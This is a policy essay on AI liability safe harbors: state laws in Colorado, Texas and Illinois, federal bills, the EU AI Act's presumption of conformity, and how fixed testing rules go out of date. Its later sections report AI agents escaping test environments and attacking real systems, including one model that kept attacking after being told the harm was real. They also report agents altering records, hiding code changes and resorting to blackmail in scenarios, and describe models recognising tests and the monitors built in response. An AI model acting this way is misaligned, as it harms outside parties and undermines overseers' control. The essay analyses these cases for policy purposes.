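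The defense applied only when the attorney general sued. The law expressly left all other claims and defenses unchanged, so a rejected job applicant could still have sued under discrimination law, and the employer could not have used this defense. The meaning of "red teaming" depended on how NIST defined or used the term, so it could change when NIST's usage did. The attorney general could also add frameworks, which gave the state a way to act if NIST fell behind.

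The best part of Colorado's defense was that only companies that found and fixed a problem could use it. The HIPAA list and the bank transfer rule both make it safer not to look for problems.

Nobody ever used the defenses in Colorado's original AI law. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, after a delay, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Worries about overregulation drove the change. The new law dropped the defenses, the duty of reasonable care and the required risk-management programs.

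In their place, companies get 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon explain that this cure period protects companies only from civil penalties and expires in 2030. It doesn't endorse any particular method, so it cannot lock in an outdated one. But it lets companies avoid penalties by fixing a problem after the state finds it, which gives them less reason to look for problems themselves. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using the frameworks anyway, to show that they took reasonable care.

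### What the Texas defense covers

The Texas law took effect on January 1, 2026, and mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide or to discriminate illegally. Only the attorney general can sue under it, though licensing agencies may add sanctions after a violation. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

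Defendants get a rebuttable presumption that they used reasonable care, and they get it whether or not they follow any framework. They also escape liability if they discover a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a company using the system or someone else
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework

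The defense requires a company to follow a framework only if it finds the violation through an internal review, not if its red team finds it, although people often describe it as a defense for following a NIST framework. For the review, the statute names the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement covering systems that produce content such as text and images. It also accepts other nationally or internationally recognized frameworks. The statute has no equivalent of Ohio's one-year grace period, so a company relying on the profile could fall out of compliance on the day NIST published a new edition.

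Unlike Colorado's law, this part of the Texas statute does not mention curing the violation. Read literally, it would exempt a company from liability even if the company found a violation and did not fix it. A court would probably resist that reading.

People injured by a company's product cannot sue under this statute, but they can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, and the defense does not apply to those suits. It should therefore have little effect on outdated practices. The same statute gives federally insured banks stronger protection, treating them as complying with its ban on discriminatory AI if they comply with all state and federal banking laws.

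### Two bills in Illinois

Illinois considered a much stronger shield in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, the developer of a very large AI model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes such as a biological weapon. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and follow the protocol until the model's release.

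The bill would have given developers immunity for following their own plans, which they could revise at any time. It required a summary of testing procedures but set no minimum for their quality, so a developer that followed weak tests would have received the same immunity as one that followed excellent tests. Ordinary negligence law would still have applied to an accident that injured 99 people and did less than $1 billion in damage.

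A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. The bill didn't specify which version of the European requirements applied. The federal option is more flexible, since an agency with access to a model can change its tests without asking the legislature.

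The provision that posed the greatest risk of lock-in resembled the grandfathering of the Boeing 737. It let a developer skip the protocol and the report for a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it had already evaluated. But detecting a difference might have required better tests, and a developer relying on old evaluations would have had legal protection without running them.

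OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The state senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

That same month, legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and each year they must review it and hire an outside auditor. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

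The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, contains no shield against injury claims. Section 30 leaves every other legal duty and remedy intact. A developer can satisfy the act by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but doing so counts as compliance only with the act itself. If the federal rules no longer meet the state's conditions, the state agency must update its guidance.

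The law could still hold practices in place, though more mildly. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious company may promise only what it is sure it can deliver. The auditor reports on compliance and internal controls, not on whether the company's tests are still good. The audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but industry groups told California's legislature in 2025 that AI auditing still lacked comprehensive standards.

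### Bills in Congress

Under the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, federally licensed organizations would audit large developers twice a year. They would assess both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. An auditor could therefore report that a company was following its framework but that the tests in it were outdated.

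The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is closer to a true safe harbor. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish and keep current documentation of how a model works and where it fails. They would lose the protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct. Because protection would depend on disclosure, the bill would not tie developers to a particular test, but a developer that disclosed a weakness would have less reason to fix it. Congress has not passed the bill.

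| Provision | Practice it protects | Text it names | Who updates the text | Strength | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A voluntary audit | A standard "identified" under the law, no edition given | Working groups and auditors | Evidence only | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 | Finding and curing violations while following a framework | Latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | NIST, ISO or the attorney general | Full defense, attorney general's suits only | Repealed before taking effect |
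| Texas, 2025 | Discovering violations | Latest NIST generative AI profile or another recognized framework, for internal reviews | NIST or another publisher | Full defense, attorney general's suits only | In force |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Following a published safety protocol | The developer's own, EU requirements or a federal agreement | The developer, the EU or a federal agency | Immunity for the largest harms unless reckless or intentional | Returned to committee in May 2026 |
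| Illinois SB 315 | Following equivalent federal rules | Rules the state designates | Federal agencies, with a state check | Deemed compliance with the act only | Signed in July 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publishing a model's documentation | None | The developer | Immunity unless reckless or deliberate | Not passed |

### Frameworks in court without a statute

A framework can affect a lawsuit even where no legislature has mentioned it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* collects cases in which judges allowed industry guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would do. In a 2000 South Carolina case, the court said evidence of industry standards and customs is often "highly probative". Many courts also consider such standards when deciding whether a product was defective, though a minority of states exclude them.

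Fryc expects NIST's framework to become a practical requirement for AI companies and suggests that following it could decide most product cases. The evidence doesn't support that second point. Hurwitz and Lu's survey of reported cases suggests the opposite, and Fryc's own examples include companies that followed industry standards and still faced punitive damages. In one example, the company knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people or correct it.

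Some pending bills would turn such evidence into a defense. Fryc describes proposals in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product-liability suits if their testing and auditing were consistent with "industry best practices". The phrase never needs updating, but it could let an industry set its own legal standard, which Hand refused to allow in the tugboat case.

### Whether a shield improves practice

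Fathom argued that SB 813 would align business incentives with safety, because companies would accept demanding standards in return for less legal risk. The Judiciary Committee thought legal risk was what made companies careful. Which view is right depends on how well lawsuits work.

Suppose a developer's current practice causes 10 units of expected harm a year. A certified practice costs 1 unit more and cuts the harm to 6. A newer practice, which the certifier has not yet accepted, costs 2 units more than the current one and cuts the harm to 3. The table shows the developer's yearly cost if courts make it pay for all the harm, and if they make it pay for only a fifth.

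| Legal position | Present practice | Certified practice | Newer practice | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm, no shield | 10 | 7 | 5 | Newer |
| Pays for all harm, certified practice shielded | 10 | 1 | 5 | Certified |
| Pays for a fifth, no shield | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | Present |
| Pays for a fifth, certified practice shielded | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | Certified |

When lawsuits work well, the shield doubles the harm, from 3 to 6, because it stops the developer from adopting the newer practice. When they work badly, the shield reduces the harm from 10 to 6, and the developer would not have adopted the newer practice either way. The committee's criticism assumed effective lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubted that AI victims could often prove what caused their losses, and if they are right, Fathom's case is stronger than the committee allowed.

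The opposite remedy is to make lawsuits stronger. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities and to defective products, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extending it to the most dangerous kinds of AI development. If such a rule raised the developer's share of the harm from a fifth to a half, the three practices would cost it 5, 4 and 3.5. It would then choose the newest without an official having to name it.

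Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that the AI system caused the harm. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets and insurance, so even a strict rule may not make it careful enough about the largest risks. A developer that must pay for every accident may also hold back a product that does more good than harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused a liability shield for AI companies in September 2026, but his refusal does not settle how much liability they should have.

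Neither Ohio's cybersecurity defense nor the medical guideline experiments settled whether safe harbors lead people to adopt better practices. California may provide a small test. If developers start buying audits that are merely "relevant" in court, then weak protection was enough to change their behavior. If few do, TechNet will look right to complain that incentives are missing.

### Testing AI models like aircraft

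Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different approach in June 2026. In an essay that the Assembly committee quotes, he argued that AI resembles cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He therefore wants the government to regulate AI somewhat as the FAA regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that failed to meet high standards.

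This would be a mandate, and approval would not necessarily protect a developer from lawsuits, just as a type certificate does not protect an aircraft manufacturer. But accepted methods can become entrenched without legal immunity, as they did in small aircraft. AI developers would face the same pressure to repeat approved tests, and would face it more often because they release models far more frequently than manufacturers certify airplanes.

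Anthropic's accompanying proposal partly avoids this by asking evaluators to judge a developer's reasoning. An evaluator would get the company's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and would publish a review of the report's rigor and any disagreement with its conclusions. The evaluator could therefore object that a test no longer measures the danger. The list of four dangers is more rigid, and someone would have to expand it if a fifth appeared.

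The company was more cautious in 2024. It expected some kind of third-party testing to become mandatory, but wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and wanted government, industry and academics to try out a testing system first. By 2026 Amodei thought the dangers had become too serious to wait. That may justify requiring tests before anyone has settled on the best ones, but doing so makes it more important that evaluators can replace them quickly.

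## The European Union's presumption of conformity for AI

The European Union can update the tests for complying with a safety law without amending the law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, states requirements in general terms, and a company that follows an officially listed technical standard gets a rebuttable presumption that it meets them. Each listing names a dated edition, so a company can follow an outdated edition and still get the presumption until the list changes. The AI list is nearly empty, but in EU medical device regulation, old editions have continued to give companies this protection for a long time.

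### From a requirement to a listed standard

The presumption matters most for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or performs a safety function in a product. Establishing the presumption takes five steps.

1. The Act states a requirement. A high-risk system must, for example, be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard that covers the requirement.
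3. Their expert committees write it, with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. Regulators presume that a system built to the listed standard meets the requirement.

The European Commission monitors the drafting of the standards but does not write them, according to its *General FAQ*. Following a standard is voluntary. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* limits the presumption to what the standard covers, so a standard on data quality gives no protection on cybersecurity.

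The Commission, a public authority, decides whether to list each edition, whereas the Pennsylvania law on injured workers gave no public authority that final decision. The drafting is less open, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies work more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

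### What the presumption is worth

Suppose a regulator suspects that a hiring tool misjudges older applicants. Without a listed standard, the company has to show that the tool's accuracy is appropriate. If the company followed a listed accuracy standard, the regulator has to show that the tool falls short anyway. Standard Intelligence's *Harmonised standards*, a vendor's guide, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof.

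Despite the presumption of conformity, the regulator can win by proving that the company departed from the standard or that the standard does not cover the problem. It can also argue that the standard is inadequate. A member state can then object formally, and the Commission can withdraw the standard's listing. Even if a system complies with the whole Act, the authorities can order its provider to fix a serious risk. Ohio's complete defense for companies that follow a cybersecurity framework protects them more.

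The presumption does not bind courts in private disputes. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about crushed stone that an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought for a youth center in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the building. The court held that a presumption based on a harmonised standard (the EU's term for a listed standard) did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the goods were fit for sale. New EU rules on defective products, which cover AI software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, also give no immunity for following a voluntary standard.

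The larger benefit may be avoiding an outside inspection. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed listed standards, and otherwise require it to hire a notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to inspect products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has applied listed standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

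Lock-in could arise because a toy maker that prefers a newer robustness test to the listed one must either run both tests or pay a notified body. American carmakers face the same extra cost if they want to use a THOR crash-test dummy.

### One standard, 18 months late

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act*. They announced measures to speed up the work, and Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, expected the first standard by the end of 2026.

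CEN and CENELEC beat that forecast slightly. They adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and the Commission listed it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In October 2026 it was the only standard listed under the Act, and the others were still in development.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for how a provider sets up and maintains its quality management system. Such procedures should become outdated slowly. Standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are more likely to name methods that go out of date.

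The delay led legislators to postpone the rules themselves.

| Rules | Original date | Date in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

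In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. The postponement also extends the Act's grandfathering. A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling the system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The original timetable would have covered a hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027. Under the new one, the tool could stay exempt for years, and its maker would have a reason to avoid redesigning it.

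### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Article 40 would give these developers a presumption of conformity too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a standard for them.

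Providers of general-purpose AI models can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published the list of signatories that August, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) by the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

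Under the safety chapter, developers should run evaluations that are at least state of the art for each systemic risk, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. The chapter doesn't specify particular tests. Evaluators should try to bring out everything a model can do, with as much effort as a realistic attacker would make, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Developers should also bring in independent evaluators.

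A developer may skip the independent evaluation if it can show that a new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. This exception could keep old results in use. The comparison relies partly on quick benchmarks, which may miss a new ability. Illinois SB 3444 contained a similar exception and would also have accepted compliance with the EU's requirements.

Signing the Code of Practice gives developers modest legal help. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways will have. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the 2026 amendments state that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A developer that uses a better method outside the Code has to explain it to the Commission,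 which is a mild reason to stay with the Code.

The Act sets no deadline for revising the Code. The Commission's AI Office must encourage revisions "as appropriate", particularly when new standards appear. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to monitor regularly whether the Code is achieving its aims, and they remove the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. Revising the Code therefore takes fewer formal steps than changing the law. Companies must reassess their own safety frameworks at least once a year, so their tests can improve while the Code's text stays the same.

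### The first enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and it used them within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some leading developers how they secure their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order changes, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales.

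The next requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside organizations that summer. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it was preparing formal investigations, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

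Both companies had signed the Code but still faced questions. The main legal doubt is whether the Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. If the Act does not cover them, even an up-to-date Code would leave some of the most serious incidents outside the Commission's reach.

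Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results independently. Without that ability, the Commission would struggle to tell whether a company's "state of the art" test was a good one.

### The medical-device list

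European medical-device law has used the same kind of presumption for decades. One of its most important standards, EN ISO 14971 on risk management, gives manufacturers a process for identifying hazards, estimating and reducing risks, and checking the results.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | CEN and CENELEC publish a European edition, with the main text of the 2007 international standard |
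| December 2019 | A new edition replaces it |
| March 2020 | The Commission updates its list under the old device law and still names the 2012 edition |
| May 2021 | A new medical-device regulation takes effect |
| July 2021 | The first list under the new regulation omits the standard altogether |
| May 2022 | The Commission lists the 2019 edition, with a 2021 amendment |

It took almost two and a half years for the new edition to be listed. The edition explicitly covered risks to the security of data and systems, which were growing for devices that connect to hospital networks. Until the listing, a manufacturer that adopted it gained no presumption of conformity, while one that followed the 2012 edition under the old law did.

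The change of law caused part of the delay. CEN and CENELEC rejected the Commission's first request for standards under the new regulation in 2020 and accepted a second in 2021. The 2016 Irish case also contributed, because the court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and the Commission then began checking them more strictly.

The problem continued after the transition. A European Commission decision added EN ISO 17665:2024, a standard for sterilizing medical products with steam, to the list for diagnostic devices only in January 2026. According to QbD Group, a consultancy, the January updates followed a request to check standards written for the old laws against the current state of the art. Later that year, the Commission replaced the listed editions of the standards for small steam sterilizers and hearing aids.

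### When the list and the state of the art disagree

Medical-device law also requires manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Between 2019 and 2022, this pointed to the new edition of EN ISO 14971, while the Commission's list included only the old edition or none. A listed edition officially keeps its presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws it, but in practice the newer edition often prevailed. Guidance from national regulators in 2021 treated the latest editions as the state of the art whether or not the Commission had listed them. Notified bodies, which inspect all but the lowest-risk devices, could ask a manufacturer why it was not using the latest edition.

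The main burden was therefore extra paperwork. Manufacturers compared the two editions clause by clause to satisfy both the list and the inspector. *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR*, from the certification company DQS, still advises them to monitor standards and document the gaps. Makers of simple devices, who mostly certify their own products, had less reason to switch, but it is hard to know how many stayed with the old edition.

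The AI Act also tells providers of high-risk systems to consider the state of the art, but it has fewer inspectors to enforce this. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include hiring, credit and education, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. Providers of the others assess their own systems. If an accuracy test in a listed standard became outdated, a hiring-software company could keep using it until a regulator investigated, and the regulator would then have to rebut the presumption of conformity. These providers would therefore probably follow the listed standard even when it lagged behind the state of the art.

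Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, have no listed standard to rely on. Both the Act and the Code require state-of-the-art evaluation, so a developer still using tests from 2023 would have little legal protection. The disadvantage is uncertainty, since the Commission and a developer may disagree about which tests are state of the art. If the Commission eventually lists a standard for these models, developers would gain certainty, but the listed tests could become outdated. The Commission could limit that risk by giving each listing an end date. Its June 2026 decision on medical devices already sets transition periods after which some older standards lose their status.

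## What a safe harbor written in 2023 would have frozen

The European Commission can drop an old standard from its list, but an American legislature that had written a testing method into a safe harbor in 2023 would have had to pass another law to remove it. No American legislature wrote such a safe harbor, but comparing the texts it would have borrowed from with records of how developers later tested their models gives a rough idea of which parts of an AI testing rule go out of date, and how fast.

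### A clause from the texts of 2023

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on AI, on October 30, 2023. It defines red-teaming as a structured search for an AI system's weaknesses, usually by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's methods. The order also required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

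A drafter would also have used NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which several state laws and bills later named. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves the choice of tests to the company.

The obvious template for the tests themselves was OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI ran GPT-4 through published exams and question sets, and recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to try to prompt it into harmful answers.

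The following clause is invented, but a legislator could have put it together from these materials by the end of 2023.

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has used reasonable care to prevent harm from the model if, before releasing it, the developer:

1. tests the model on published question sets about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity;
2. has experts in those fields red-team the model by prompting it;
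3. corrects the flaws they find, or adds guardrails against them; and
4. manages the remaining risk according to version 1.0 of the NIST framework.

This is deemed compliance, with named methods and a fixed reference, so it is the kind of safe harbor most likely to go stale.

Better methods already existed in 2023, at least in outline. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found that it could not do so effectively. The executive order required companies to report red-team results on a model's use of software tools and its possible self-replication. A far-sighted drafter could have included such tests, but most would probably have chosen question sets and expert prompting, because companies already used those methods and could document them.

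### Exams that models now pass

GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, came out in November 2023. Experts in the relevant field got about 65 percent right and GPT-4 got about 39 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. By the end of 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent on its hardest questions. Once every leading model scores that high, a developer cannot use the test to determine whether the newest one is more dangerous than the last.

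The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent on the test.

The invented clause sets no pass mark, so a developer would meet its first condition whatever the model scored. A legislature could have added a pass mark, but one chosen in 2023 would have been wrong within two years. By then, nearly every new model would have failed it, and companies would have pressed for an easier exam.

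A question set also measures knowledge, whereas the danger depends on how much more a person could do with the model's help, which testers call "uplift". One way to measure uplift is to give the same task to people with and without the model. On November 24, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* announced a request for public comment on a draft about such evaluations. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current term for advanced AI.) The executive order had called for NIST to issue red-teaming guidelines by July 2024, and more than two years after that date the agency was still asking the public how to do one important kind of test.

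The clause's third condition, guardrails, has a similar weakness. In May 2026, a NIST scientist published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so a defense that stops a fixed list of attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

### The computing threshold

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that rivaled the leading American ones when it came out in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold in the executive order.

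The order used the threshold to decide who had to report, so a capable small model would have escaped attention. A safe harbor would use it to decide who gets protection. DeepSeek's developers would get none and would remain under ordinary negligence law, with no legal incentive to use the old tests. The companies with the largest training runs, which also tend to have the most capable models, would have a legal incentive to keep using those tests, and more companies would qualify each year as runs grew.

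OpenAI now keeps two frameworks, apparently to avoid being stuck with a legal threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal compliance and depends on the computing thresholds that laws set. Its Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds, sets out OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks as its practices change. This suggests that an outdated legal test need not stop a company from doing more. But OpenAI wrote both documents without a liability shield, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done with one.

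### Models that act

A question set tests a model's answers, but since 2023 developers have turned models into agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the agents complete half the time. For GPT-4, that time was about five minutes on software tasks. METR found in 2025 that it had been doubling about every seven months across successive models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, it now doubles roughly every four months.

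The difference between those rates is large over the life of a statute. In three years, five minutes would grow to about three hours if the length doubled every seven months, and to about 43 hours if it doubled every four. Actual growth since 2023 falls between the two because the pace picked up along the way. At either rate, an expert who spends an afternoon typing questions into a chat window sees very little of what the model can do.

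Longer tasks also give models new ways to misbehave. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a change to a program's code, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else. A model has no opportunity to do these things while answering a biology exam. In Anthropic's earlier research, some models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, and the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing that behavior in the original tests.

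Developers added several kinds of assessment in response, none of which appears in the 2023 clause. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for its Claude 4 models was the company's first to assess in detail whether the models pursued goals their developers did not intend. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* added tools from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. In October, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, by which it meant autonomous actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

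These reports show how much changed in under a year, though they are one company's accounts of its own models and do not prove that the newer assessments catch every problem. A legislature that had updated the clause in early 2025 would have missed all of those assessments.

### Models that can tell they are in a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's ordinary behavior if the model can tell it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from evaluations and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

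The experiment measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether recognizing it makes them behave better. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a good result reflects how the model acts elsewhere. Published question sets are especially easy to recognize because the model's training data may contain copies.

The 2023 clause would treat a clean result the same whether or not the model recognized the test. Interpretability may help, because a researcher who can see signs of recognition inside the model does not have to rely on its answers.

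The opposite mistake turned out to matter just as much in 2026, when models went on treating the real internet as a test.

### Tests that reached real websites

By late July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs.

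The company later widened its search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes what turned up:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code.
- An internal research model attacked systems belonging to third parties.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products, because the purpose was to find out what they could do. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four cases.

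Four models in 481 million transcripts is a misleadingly low rate, because most of those transcripts presumably involved no hacking task and no open connection. It would be more useful to know how often a model attacked a real target when a hacking test accidentally went online, and the total number of transcripts doesn't help us estimate that.

In a follow-up, Anthropic tested whether the models had simply believed their instructions and would have stopped had they known better. It edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic also pointed out that the models stuck to the exercises they were given, never tried to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop the task.

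In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20 percent to that work's computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or test, Fortune (2026) reported.

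In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. The company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI had again paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

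Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further safeguard, a program that watches for a model probing the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company's reviews of tests run in its own environment found configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems.

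### Whether the clause would have protected them

Suppose a company had met all four conditions of the 2023 clause and then kept running tests with live internet access after both developers stopped. If one of its models attacked a business's website during a test, could the business recover its losses?

The clause protects a developer that tests "before releasing" a model. The model that attacked the website had not been released, and the developer might not have finished the required tests. The developer's protection would depend on wording that a drafter in 2023 had little reason to think about, since few people then expected a test to harm a third party.

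| What the clause protects against | Harm from a released model | Harm during a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claims over released models | Protected | Ordinary negligence applies |
| Claims over any model that has passed the required tests | Protected | Protected only once the tests are complete |
| Claims arising from developing, testing or releasing a model | Protected | Protected |

Under the widest wording, the business would lose because the clause has no condition on network access, so leaving the connection open would not breach it. The business would lose even if it proved that two leading companies had cut the connection because of similar accidents. Under ordinary negligence law, that would be powerful evidence, much like the evidence that the four tugs sheltered because their masters had heard the forecast. The business could also use it under a rebuttable presumption.

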